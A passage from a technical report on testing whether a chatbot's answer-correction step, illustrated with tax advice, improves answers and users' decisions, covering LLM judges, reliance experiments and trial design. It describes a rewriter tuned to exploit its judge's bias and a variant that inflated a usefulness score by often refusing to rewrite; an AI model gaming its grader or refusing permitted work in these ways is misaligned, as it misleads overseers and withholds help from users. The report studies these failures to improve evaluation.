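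*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that for any fixed λ the estimate is right on average, even if the judge is biased, and that a well-chosen λ makes it at least as precise as an estimate from human labels alone. The same calculation can compare drafts with corrected answers, using the change in each pair.

The table compares the options when the judge has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the true fault rate is 10%, and there are 200 random human labels and unlimited judged answers.

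| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.2 points |
| Judged rate corrected for sensitivity and specificity | ±5.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best λ | ±3.2 points |

Correcting for the judge's sensitivity and specificity does worse here than using human labels alone. By Lee and colleagues' formula, the correction does better with a judge this accurate only when between 17% and 83% of the answers are faulty. With 95% sensitivity and specificity, the lower limit falls to about 6%. Lee and colleagues also tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of answers, and none was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone.

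A weak judge adds little under any method. If Qwen's verdicts matched human labels no better on corrected answers than on the originals, combining them with 200 human labels would be like having about 234 human labels.

Each version of the answers needs its own labels, because reusing old ones isn't safe. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can go wrong if the labelled answers contain a different share of faults from the answers in the test. The sensitivity and specificity correction allows for that difference, but it assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same, and the Leiden figures cast doubt on that for edited text. Labels on drafts therefore shouldn't be used to correct the score of the edited versions.

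The correction also needs enough labels. Crayton tried it with 48 labels per prompt and got a difference of 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference between two false-alarm rates in the 20% to 30% range takes about 292 sound answers for each version.

Using earlier results to choose which answer to label next can save effort, but it breaks the assumptions of the basic methods. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes recent extensions that allow for it. It is simpler to fix the groups and sampling rates in advance, as in the cardiology review, and weight the results.

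### Tuning the rewriter against its judge

Developers improve a rewriter by trying different prompts and keeping the one that scores best. If the same judge scores these prompts and later grades the test, part of the measured gain may come from the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge tends to accept any sentence that contains "for most taxpayers". Tuning would favour prompts that add the phrase everywhere, including to the October filing date, where it is unnecessary.

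A judge that scores answers higher for including "for most taxpayers" will do the same with new answers, so keeping the tuning drafts out of the test doesn't remove this bias. Detecting it requires a different measure, preferably human labels.

In the Microsoft and Goodfire study, Hu and colleagues used software to improve their rewriting prompts automatically. In the public version of the experiment, 60% of the score that guided the software depended on passing the harm filter, 30% on relevance and 10% on a separate check for harm. Passing that filter was therefore weak evidence that a rewrite was safe. As a sensible precaution, people labelled all 117 rewrites shown in the main experiment.

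Those labels were also used to check an automatic grader, which agreed with people on every rewrite at the study's threshold for harm. But people had found all 117 rewrites safe, so the check could measure only specificity, not whether the grader would have caught a harmful rewrite. Measuring sensitivity requires faulty answers in the labelled set, so an operator whose corrected answers are nearly all sound may need to add some faulty ones on purpose.

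A later analysis of the public experiment suggests that a usefulness score can favour a version that often refuses instead of rewriting. The version with a single prompt and an instruction to rewrite every flagged answer had the highest usefulness score of the four compared, with 200 of 230 answers counted as useful. But another model classified 46% of that version's rewrites as refusals, compared with 21% for the design that Hu and colleagues had selected, and rated it the least helpful. The usefulness score didn't penalise these refusals because it accepts relevant ones. No person checked these ratings.

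An operator can guard against this by keeping one judge from another model family out of the tuning and reserving a set of human-labelled answers for the end. If faulty answers fall by 20 points by the tuning judge's labels but by 5 points by human labels, the other 15 points probably come from the judge's errors. After a change to the filter or verifier, Hu and colleagues advise collecting newly flagged answers and labelling them independently.

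## What experiments show about users' reliance

With good human labels, researchers can tell whether a corrected answer contains fewer faults than the draft, but not whether the taxpayer pays on time, because that depends on whether she follows the answer. Several experiments have tested how people respond when AI advice sounds less certain, carries a warning or doesn't appear.

### Measuring reliance

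Overreliance means following a high share of wrong advice, and underreliance means following a low share of right advice. The gap between the two shares measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, so someone who follows 90% of both isn't telling them apart.

Suppose taxpayers ask a chatbot 100 questions and its advice is right in 80 cases. They follow 90% of the right advice and 80% of the wrong advice. When they don't follow the advice, they work out the answer themselves and are right half the time. The operator then hedges every answer, which lowers the share of advice they follow by 20 percentage points, for right and wrong advice alike.

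| | Original wording | Hedged wording |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 72 of 80 | 56 of 80 |
| Wrong advice followed | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Correct after following right advice | 72 | 56 |
| Correct after setting right advice aside | 4 | 12 |
| Correct after setting wrong advice aside | 2 | 4 |
| **Correct decisions in total** | **78** | **72** |

Hedging reduces overreliance, since people now act on 12 wrong answers instead of 16. But they also make six fewer correct decisions, because they have swapped advice that is right 80% of the time for their own judgement, which is right 50% of the time. If advice is right in a share a of cases, people alone are right in a share h, and hedging lowers both rates by δ, then

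change in correct decisions = δ × (h − a).

Here that is 0.20 × (0.50 − 0.80), or −6 points. The same hedging would help people who do better without the advice. Whether less reliance is good in an experiment therefore depends on how accurate the researchers made the advice.

Whether people seem to get better or worse at telling right advice from wrong also depends on how a study measures that ability. In the example, the gap between the two rates stays at 10 points, while their ratio rises from 1.13 to 1.17, which looks like an improvement. But d′, a measure from signal detection theory that converts each rate to a position on a normal curve before subtracting, falls from 0.44 to 0.27. A study should therefore report both rates and the number of correct decisions, not just one summary figure.

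Following advice is also not the same as agreeing with it, because people may reach the same answer on their own. One solution is to have people answer first, show them the advice and let them answer again. If the answer is a number, researchers can then calculate the weight of advice:

weight = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

Someone who guesses 400, sees advice of 600 and settles on 500 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. But this measure requires people to answer before seeing the advice, which makes them think harder than they might in ordinary use.

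### Three ways correction could help

The correction step can improve decisions by fixing wrong answers, even if people rely on the chatbot as before. If it fixes half of the 20 wrong answers in the example, correct decisions rise from 78 to 86.5 on average.

The new wording keeps the content of the advice the same but leads people to follow it less often when it is wrong. Even if they rejected all 20 wrong answers and still followed 90% of the right ones, they would make only 86 correct decisions, because they have to guess after rejecting a wrong answer. In this example, correcting half of the wrong answers helps slightly more than getting people to reject all of them.

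A visible sign of correction, such as the label "We checked this answer against IRS guidance and changed one sentence," might make the user more careful, or it might reassure her that someone has already checked the answer.

The experiments on hedges, disclaimers and confidence scores test wording or labels. The experiments on withheld advice and on showing an AI's separate assessments come closer to testing a visible sign of correction, but their participants were not told that anything had been corrected. No experiment in this section compared people given the original drafts with people given silently corrected versions, so none directly tests the effect of better content.

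That effect may be smaller than calculated. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews a study in which members of the public used leading language models to work out what was wrong with a patient and what to do about it. The models did well when tested alone, but people using them did worse than the models and no better than people using their ordinary resources.

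### Hedges

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight questions. Everyone could look things up elsewhere. For two of the AI groups, half of the answers, chosen at random, began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The rest of each answer was identical, so the experiment tests wording alone.

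| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |

First-person hedges reduced users' agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction, which could have been due to chance. Participants without AI gave the same answer as the AI 58.4% of the time without seeing its answers, which shows how much agreement can occur without reliance.

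That group also had the highest accuracy. The AI was right only half the time, while people working alone were right about three quarters of the time, so almost anything that made people follow it less would have helped. The gain doesn't show that the same hedges would help users of a system that is right 90% of the time.

The table shows an exploratory comparison of hedged and unhedged answers within the two groups that saw hedges.

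| | AI right: unhedged / hedged | AI wrong: unhedged / hedged |
|---|---|---|
| First-person hedges | 92.2% / 89.2% correct | 43.6% / 52.0% correct |
| Impersonal hedges | 94.8% / 83.1% correct | 32.8% / 48.0% correct |

A first-person hedge made users' decisions 3.0 points worse when the answer was right and 8.4 points better when it was wrong. At those rates, it improves decisions overall only if fewer than about 74% of the hedged answers are right (8.4 / (8.4 + 3.0) = 0.74). For the impersonal hedge, the limit is about 57%. These limits are rough because they come from small differences on eight questions, but they suggest that a correction step should hedge only claims that are quite likely to be wrong, and that hedging most of what a good model writes would make decisions worse.

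Much of the benefit came from answers that had no hedge. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the first-person group were correct 43.6% of the time, compared with 32.8% in the impersonal group and 33.0% among people who never saw a hedge. Seeing a few first-person hedges may have made people more careful with everything the system told them. People in the first-person group were also less willing to use the system again (2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 among people who never saw a hedge).

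The phrases that a correction step typically adds, such as "most taxpayers" or "probably", are more like the impersonal hedges than the first-person ones. They also sit inside a sentence instead of opening the answer, so readers may notice them less. People may not act on a hedge even when it matches the answer's chance of being right.

### Disclaimers, highlighting and missing answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three other ways to make people more careful. They recruited 400 people and kept 397 in the analysis. Each person answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o and answered again, with a small bonus for accuracy. The advice came in one of four forms:

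- the plain answer with a short explanation
- the same text with a reminder to verify it
- the same text with the words the model was least sure of highlighted in red or pink
- an argument that supported an answer without stating it

The researchers made right and wrong advice equally common on the LSAT questions. They measured reliance only where the advice differed from a person's first answer, and counted the advice as followed if the person switched to it.

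| LSAT questions | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

Highlighting and implicit answers significantly reduced overreliance. People also followed less of the right advice, but that drop could have been due to chance. If 80 of 100 pieces of advice were right, highlighting at the observed rates would stop people from following about 11 right answers and only 4 wrong ones.

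On the LSAT questions, the plain reminder was the only form that significantly improved the ratio of the two rates, from 1.17 to 1.62. That is a surprisingly large effect for one sentence, and there is reason to doubt it, because the p-value was 0.04 in a study that made many comparisons without adjusting for them, and the final LSAT scores of the four groups didn't differ significantly. On the jars, no form significantly improved the ratio.

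On the jars, leaving the answer implicit reduced how often people followed helpful advice from 91% to 67%, when Bo and colleagues counted any movement towards the advice as following it. People had to do the last step of the calculation themselves, and many apparently decided it wasn't worth the effort. Relative to the time they took on their first answer, they also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people who saw the number.

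Other evidence that general warnings work is weak too. In a study of medical students that Blanchard and colleagues review, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how much diagnostic advice the students took. A notice under every answer gives readers no reason to doubt one answer more than another, and they may soon stop seeing it. More specific information seems to work better. In another study in the review, descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task.

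This favours attaching warnings to single claims. A taxpayer who sees "We could not confirm this in IRS guidance" beside the sentence on state taxes knows what to check, but a disclaimer at the foot of the page doesn't identify the doubtful claim. Neither study tested warnings of exactly this kind, so the advantage is plausible but not established.

Bo and colleagues also asked people how confident they were before and after the advice. On the LSAT questions, confidence rose more when people had made the wrong choice about whether to follow the advice than when they had made the right one. If an operator asks users whether an answer helped, the most positive replies could therefore come from people the answer misled.

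### Explanations, sources and inconsistencies

Correcting advice can change more than its hedges. Quoting the IRS adds a source, and a rewriter may add a reason for the new claim or remove a contradiction between two sentences. In 2025, Kim and colleagues tested such features with people who used a language model to answer factual questions.

As Blanchard and colleagues summarise the results, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Explanations also made answers seem better and led people to ask fewer follow-up questions. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources or contained noticeable inconsistencies. The summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so we can't use it to estimate how many decisions would change.

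The difference probably arises because a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make it feel complete without giving the reader any way to check it. If a correction step has already found the line in the IRS reminder that supports the payment date, linking to that line takes almost no extra work. Adding a sentence to explain why the date is right is riskier, because the explanation would sound just as persuasive if the date were wrong.

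### Confidence scores, accurate and overstated

A system can show a confidence score instead of hedging. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), 184 people solved logic puzzles with AI recommendations that came with confidence scores. Every participant saw both calibrated and miscalibrated scores. Advice with calibrated scores raised accuracy by 20% (95% interval: 18% to 23%). With miscalibrated scores, the estimated gain was 2%, and the true gain may have been zero.

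People accepted wrong recommendations more often when the AI expressed high confidence, and rejected correct ones when its miscalibrated confidence scores were low. This supports matching wording to accuracy and removing needless hedges. The evidence about wording is indirect, though, because readers can easily compare scores such as 60% and 90% but disagree about what "likely" means.

By contrast, an earlier study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people made better decisions when the confidence shown with the advice was overstated. People chose between two options, such as which of two periods an artwork came from or which of two cities a photograph showed, by moving a pointer along a scale. They moved it further towards one end the surer they were. A marker then showed the advice on the same scale, and they could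 move the pointer again.

The researchers first collected 7,871 answers to train a model of how people react to such advice. They then used this model to choose a formula for adjusting the confidence shown:

confidence shown = σ(α × logit(c) + β),

where c is the original confidence in the recommended option, and σ and logit are the same transformations that Yeh and colleagues use to calibrate hedges. With α = 2 and β = 0, for instance, a confidence of 0.70 becomes 0.84 and 0.90 becomes 0.99. The recommended option never changes. In simulations and in tests with hundreds of people on four tasks, people's final answers improved when the advice sounded more certain than it should have.

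In the first round of data, people seem to have used good advice too little, which may explain why overstating its confidence helped. The advice was right about 80% of the time. People working alone were right between 64% and 73% of the time, depending on the task, and only 74% to 77% of the time after seeing the advice. They would have done better by copying every recommendation. In this situation, which is the reverse of the worked example, overstated confidence helps because it pushes people to follow more of the advice.

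Several things limit how far the result carries to written advice:

- The advice was a mark on a scale, with no sentences or reasons. Written advice is often persuasive already. In Kim and colleagues' study, people who saw unhedged answers were misled by 67% of the wrong ones.
- Participants knew that the advice was about 80% accurate. Chatbot users rarely know anything of the kind, so they have less to set against a confident tone.
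- The adjustment kept the order of the scores, so advice that had been surer still looked surer. A rewriter that makes every sentence sound certain destroys that information. If the miscalibrated scores in the puzzle study also broke the order, the two results may not conflict at all.
- The researchers gave no feedback on individual answers. Users who discover that "certain" often means "probably" may stop believing it.

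Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their system can mislead people and say that their method isn't suitable for practical use. The lesson for a correction step is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Users can do worse when they underuse good advice, so a needless "probably" on the April 15 payment date can hurt them. The correction step should remove that hedge, but it shouldn't tell the taxpayer that her refund will certainly arrive within 21 days.

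### Withholding advice

Withholding some answers may also change how people treat the answers they do receive. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* with eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or a way to pay off debt. Each decision had four or five options, two of them good. People chose an option, saw the AI's message and could then change their choice.

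The AI always gave advice to one group. For the other group, it replied "No advice available" on two randomly chosen decisions out of the middle four. The instructions described this as a deliberate policy of advising only when advice would be useful. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option. The analysis covers 455 people.

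| Share switching to the recommended option | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skills highly (115) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Withholding raised acceptance by 15.1 points among the self-rated experts and lowered it by 5.3 points among the others. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant, but the fall among the others could have been due to chance. The two effects almost exactly cancel out when weighted by group size, so an operator who looked only at the average would conclude that withholding has no effect.

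Among self-rated experts, sometimes withholding advice mostly prevented a decline in how often they accepted it after a wrong first choice. In these cases, those who always got advice accepted 56.7% of it early on and 41.4% later, while acceptance among those who sometimes got none rose from 60.6% to 67.2%. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to mental effort, because experts who had a break from weighing advice reported finding the task less demanding. But by their own estimate, lower effort accounts for an increase of about 2.3 percentage points, far less than the 15-point difference.

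The advice in this experiment was always right, so the experiment couldn't measure overreliance. Confident users who became more receptive might also have accepted more wrong advice. The AI also withheld advice at random, whereas a correction step withholds it when the evidence is poor, and users might learn to treat missing advice as a warning. The finding that one withheld answer can affect what people do with the next few still applies to a correction step. A test on single stored answers can't detect this effect.

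### Showing that the checks agree

An operator might want to show users the results of its checks, for example that two verifiers both accepted an answer. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) ran a relevant experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, although it wasn't about correction. In it, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right in 75% of cases. Some saw only the overall verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, and in half of the groups each verdict came with an explanation.

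The table gives the two extremes. Each figure is a share of all decisions.

| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 50.8% | 58.0% |
| Rejected right advice | 24.2% | 17.0% |
| Followed wrong advice | 14.1% | 16.1% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 10.9% | 8.9% |
| **Correct decisions** | **61.8%** | **66.9%** |

Correct decisions rose by five points, which a study measuring only accuracy would have reported as a success, but people had not become better at spotting bad advice. They followed 77% of the right advice, up from 68%, and 65% of the wrong advice, up from 56%. Following more advice of both kinds led to more correct decisions because the advice was right three times out of four. If it had been right half the time, the same rates would have raised correct decisions by less than one point. People who ignored the extra information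 and accepted all the advice would have been right 75% of the time.

The change came from cases where the photographs and the technical details led to the same verdict. Showing people this agreement raised the share of correct advice they followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, but cut the share of wrong advice they rejected from 37.5% to 25.0%. The agreement was no evidence that the advice was correct, because Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two verdicts matched. When the verdicts conflicted, showing the conflict made almost no difference.

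These breakdowns need some caution because the planned test of whether separate verdicts improved decisions overall fell short of significance (p = 0.074), and the AI was wrong about only eight cars of each type. Still, the result fits Kim and colleagues' finding that explaining how the system reached its answer makes the answer more convincing, whether it is right or wrong.

All of the verdicts came from one model, so they could share the same mistakes, just as a verifier and a judge can. A label such as "Two checks confirmed this answer" would probably also raise trust in errors that both checks missed. Pointing the taxpayer to the sentence in the IRS reminder is safer, because she can read it and check whether it applies to her.

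### When errors become rarer

Over months, correction could make people less likely to catch the errors that remain, because they may trust a chatbot more and check it less as it makes fewer visible mistakes. The experiments above could hardly have detected this effect. Typical participants spent between 10 and 21 minutes on the four studies by Kim, Bo, Wolczynski, Mishra and their colleagues. People who judged cars or made financial decisions also never learned whether the advice was right, so they couldn't notice that errors were rare.

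A short calculation shows when the cost could outweigh the benefit. Suppose that people follow a share w of wrong advice, and correction removes a share s of the errors. The number of errors they act on stays the same if their rate of following wrong advice rises to

w / (1 − s).

A careful user who follows only 30% of wrong advice acts on 6 of 20 errors. If correction removes half of the errors but she comes to follow 60% of wrong advice, she still acts on 6 of the remaining 10. An accountant who used to check every figure but no longer does could become this much more reliant. The taxpayers in the worked example already follow 80% of wrong advice, so they act on 16 of 20 errors. With 10 errors left, they can act on at most 10, even if they follow all the advice.

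The danger that users will check less is greatest for careful users of a system whose correction step removes few errors. People who rarely check anything can't check much less than they already do. In Kim and colleagues' study, people without AI used their own internet search for 92.9% of their answers. People given unhedged AI answers did so for 19.1%, even though the AI answers were wrong half the time.

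Good advice alone may not always make people less critical. In the finance experiment, the self-rated experts who always got advice accepted less of it over time, although all of it was right. The decline might have been due to chance (p = 0.08), and the experts might have reacted differently if they had known how good the advice was.

An error count doesn't show which errors remain. A verifier is more likely to catch a date that plainly contradicts the source than a condition that applies to only some taxpayers. If it removes the obvious errors, people will follow a larger share of the remaining wrong advice because those errors are harder to notice, even if they trust the system no more than before.

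Correction can also remove the clues that help people catch an error. Suppose a draft tells a taxpayer in one sentence that tax is due in April and in another that she can pay in October. She may notice the contradiction and look up the date. If the verifier wrongly rejects the April date and the rewriter changes it to October, the answer becomes consistent and fluent but wrong. The rewriter should therefore resolve a contradiction only when it has evidence for the version it keeps. Otherwise, leaving the contradiction visible with a warning beside it gives her a better chance of finding the mistake.

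## Testing whether corrected advice changes decisions

If the offline test shows that a correction step fixes many more answers than it breaks, an operator can justify a randomised experiment with people. Participants read different versions of the same answers, then make decisions that the researchers can mark as right or wrong.

### Five versions of one answer

The table uses the tax draft's false sentence about payment to show what each of the five groups would read.

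| Group | What the taxpayer reads | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "It also gives you until October 15 to pay what you owe." | | |
| Paraphrase | "You also have until October 15 to pay any tax due." | Original | Rewording alone |
| Hedges alone | "It probably also gives you until October 15 to pay what you owe." | Original | Weaker wording, with the error still there |
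| Silent correction | "For most taxpayers, any tax owed is still due on April 15." | Paraphrase | Corrected content |
| Marked correction | The corrected sentence, plus "We changed this sentence after checking IRS guidance." | Silent correction | The label |

The paraphrase group is needed because a rewriter that makes a sentence more accurate may also make it shorter or smoother. The same model should write the paraphrases and the corrections. People should check the paraphrases, since the models that Belem and colleagues tested often changed how certain a sentence sounded.

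Paraphrases and hedges should appear only where the correction step would have edited the draft. Each participant should stay in one group, because hedges on some answers may make people warier of the others, as Kim and colleagues' results suggest.

Overreliance is hard to compare across these groups because the two corrected groups see fewer wrong answers, and the ones that remain are probably harder to spot. A fair comparison uses only the errors that the correction step missed, because all five groups read those with the same wording. Any difference beyond chance must come from the other answers people have seen. For example, someone who has read several "We changed this sentence" labels may assume that an unlabelled answer has passed the check.

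### Questions, errors and payment

Every test question needs a known answer. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) had three doctors revise ten medical scenarios until they agreed on what each patient should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Accountants could prepare answers to tax questions in the same way.

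In this study, from Blanchard and colleagues' review, people did worse than the models they used, partly because of how they asked. Some users left out important symptoms, and a relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of their conversations, compared with 94.9% of cases when the models received the whole scenario. A prewritten question would hide that problem, but it ensures that every group starts from the same draft. A reasonable compromise is to give everyone the same first question and let them ask their own follow-ups.

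The errors should mostly be natural ones from the operator's stored drafts, because the experiment is meant to test the edits that the correction step really makes. Planted errors let researchers control what is wrong and how often. But in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also told the model to defend its planted errors when users challenged it, which a live model might not do. Planted errors are still useful for rare, dangerous faults, if researchers analyse them separately.

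In a pilot for *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) showed 21 people one answer that broke a stated requirement and another that contradicted its source. Six people found the broken requirement and only one found the factual error, so the main study left factual errors out. A test of factual correction has to include them. It can measure whether correction improves decisions on errors this hard to spot, but it can't show whether people become less alert to them, because hardly anyone noticed them to begin with.

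Participants should earn a bonus for correct decisions, which gives them a reason to use good advice and question bad advice. Zheng and colleagues promised £0.20 for careful answers without mentioning errors, then paid everyone who finished and passed the attention checks. Not mentioning errors is sensible, since a warning would change how people treat the advice.

Half of each group could decide both before and after reading the advice, as in Bo and colleagues' study. Researchers could then calculate the share of cases in which people change to the advised answer, which Ibrahim and colleagues call the switch fraction. The other half could decide once, after reading the advice, as they would in ordinary use.

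The main outcome should be the share of correct decisions, with overreliance reported beside it, because *The Decision to Verify* (2026) warns that rejecting good advice can be as harmful as accepting bad advice.

### How many people

Suppose that people follow 40% of wrong advice, and the researchers want to detect a fall to 30%. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level, the number of decisions on wrong advice in each group is

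n = 7.85 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

With p₁ = 0.40 and p₂ = 0.30, this is 7.85 × 0.45 / 0.01, or about 350 people. If the researchers count only people whose first answer differed from the wrong advice, and 30% of first answers match it, they need to recruit 500. A Bonferroni correction for the four comparisons in the table also raises 350 to about 500.

The formula assumes that the decisions are independent. Several decisions by one person are not, because a trusting person tends to accept one wrong answer after another. If each person makes m decisions on wrong advice, and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between people, the number of decisions must grow by a factor of

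1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

A pilot study should estimate ρ. The table uses a rough value of 0.2, based on Biswas and Lin (2026), who found in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* that differences between conversations accounted for 0.207 of the variation in whether users visibly questioned an AI answer.

| Wrong answers each person sees | Decisions needed per group | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350 | 350 |
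| 3 | 490 | 165 |
| 6 | 710 | 120 |
| 12 | 1,130 | 95 |

Doubling the number of wrong answers from 6 to 12 reduces each group by only about 25 people, and no number of repeats could bring a group below about 70. Doubling would also lengthen the experiment and might teach participants to expect errors. The researchers also need many different questions, because a result based on only a few may not hold for others. Zheng and colleagues used 18 different errors, and their statistical model allowed for differences between scenarios as well as between people.

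An experiment large enough to detect a change in overreliance may still be too small to detect a change in its main outcome, correct decisions. If people who reject wrong advice find the right answer half the time, reducing overreliance from 40% to 30% raises correct decisions on those questions only from 30% to 35%. Detecting that increase takes about 1,370 independent decisions per group, or roughly 460 people who each see six wrong answers. The hedges determine the size of the experiment, because the silent correction should need a much smaller sample. Replacing a wrong answer with a right one is likely to change many more decisions than adding "probably".

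### What simulated participants can do

Recruiting hundreds of people is expensive, so researchers have tested whether language models could stand in for them. Wang and Hu (2026) tested this for reliance on AI answers in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* They used an earlier study, Rel-A.I., where 50 people read the start of an AI answer and chose whether to use it or look up the answer themselves. The AI answers began with wording that expressed strong, moderate or weak confidence, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I'm not sure it's".

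The closest simulated user, a model called Mistral Small, missed the human reliance rates by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Strong wording increased people's use of the answer by 77 points over weak wording, but increased Mistral Small's by only about 32. The model ranked the conditions in roughly the right order, so its results could suggest that hedges reduce reliance, but they would badly underestimate the reduction. For differences between subjects such as mathematics and law, its average error was 8.3 points, compared with 4.6 for assuming no difference. Wang and Hu tested only older open models, so a current one may do better.

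Research on other tasks gives little reason to expect more capable models to solve the problem. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people. The simulated users gave more positive feedback than the people did, and more capable models weren't reliably more realistic. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) found that using larger models or combining models didn't reliably improve the match with human experimental results.

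Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that an AI agent's measured success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the user. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Bean and colleagues reran their medical experiment with simulated patients. The simulated patients did better than the real participants, and the two groups' results were only weakly correlated.

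*Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), however, describes work by Hewitt and colleagues in which GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative strength of effects in many social science experiments, often better than human experts. Such predictions might help an operator choose which labels to test first, but they don't show how much a label would affect reliance.

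Simulated participants are more useful for finding flaws in the experiment before anyone recruits people. In *UnexpectedParrots*, Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026) have 50 simulated participants answer a draft questionnaire, then examine the reasoning behind their answers for signs that they understood a question differently. One draft asked how often people had encountered AI-made content online. Some simulated participants answered "rarely" because they doubted they could recognise it, so the question mixed exposure with the ability to recognise AI-made content. This use doesn't require realistic answers, because a researcher can judge whether the ambiguity is real. In the tax experiment, it might reveal that "When would you pay?" could mean the legal deadline or the day the money is available.

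### Randomising at the flag

A laboratory experiment can't show what people do when their own money is at stake, which is a reason to continue the test in live use. But the correction step leaves most answers unchanged, which makes its effect harder to detect there. If it edits 5% of answers, a 10-point effect on those answers averages to half a point across all of them. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting an effect 20 times smaller takes 400 times as many answers.

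Suppose 350 edited answers per group are enough and 5% of answers are edited. The service then has to handle 7,000 answers per group to collect them. Analysing every answer instead would require 140,000 per group, or 20 times as much traffic. *Zero to Hero* (2021) gives the same 20-fold saving as a rule of thumb for online experiments in which 5% of users encounter the change.

The comparison group must contain drafts that the correction step would have edited. *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* (2024) notes that identifying such cases in online experiments can take a lot of resources, but here the correction step already does most of the processing needed. The operator runs it on every draft, and when an edit is ready, the software randomly sends either the original draft or the edited version. Randomising earlier, when the detector first raises a flag, would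 include drafts that the verifier later clears and so dilute the effect again.

This arrangement also makes both groups wait equally long, so a difference in behaviour can't come from the delay. An operator that wants to measure the effect of the whole product, including the delay, needs another group that receives its drafts immediately.

The software can choose again at random which version to show each time a person receives a flagged answer. Liao, Klasnja and colleagues (2015) proposed this design for health apps in *Micro-Randomized Trials in mHealth*, where one participant might be randomised hundreds or thousands of times. *Multi-Level Micro-Randomized Trial* (2020) extends it to more than two options, so an operator could compare the draft, the silent correction and the marked correction at once.

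Repeated randomisation suits immediate effects, such as whether a taxpayer asks for a source. It can't show whether months of corrected answers make taxpayers less careful, because everyone receives a mixture of corrected and uncorrected answers. To test for this longer-term effect, the software should randomise each user once, at the first flagged answer, and then treat all that user's later answers the same way. The analysis should count everything the user does from then on, even on days without a flagged answer. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) describes this way of counting.

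### Leaving known faults uncorrected

Randomising at the flag means that some people receive a draft even though the system already has evidence against it. They may be no worse off than before the correction step existed, but the operator now knows that this particular answer is probably wrong. If the IRS reminder plainly contradicts the payment date, it is hard to justify sending the October date to a real taxpayer for the sake of a comparison.

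Showing some users the original draft is easier to defend when nobody knows whether the edit helps. About half of the cardiology verifier's flags were false alarms, and launching a step like that without a comparison group could harm more people than the experiment would. The operator can therefore limit the original drafts to cases where the evidence for the correction is weak and a mistake would do little harm. For well-supported corrections of serious mistakes, it can compare a silent correction with a marked one, so that everyone gets the right date.

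In a laboratory study of AI advice, participants can give consent and make decisions about an invented taxpayer. They might still believe a false deadline afterward, so the researchers should explain every error at the end, as Zheng and colleagues did with the errors they planted. A live experiment should have an independent ethics review, a rule for stopping early and a plan to send the corrected answer to the comparison group while it can still help, which in the tax example means by April 15.

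### Signs of reliance in conversation logs

The operator of a live service rarely learns what people decide. It can ask a sample of users afterwards, but most of its evidence will come from conversation logs.

Biswas and Lin used a language model to label users' replies to chatbots in 489,283 exchanges from two public collections. If a chatbot tells a taxpayer that she can pay in October, "Where does the IRS say that?" counts as checking, "No, it's April" counts as challenging, and carrying on without objection counts as accepting. Of the 368,644 replies to a claim or recommendation the user could check, 28.7% were checks or challenges.

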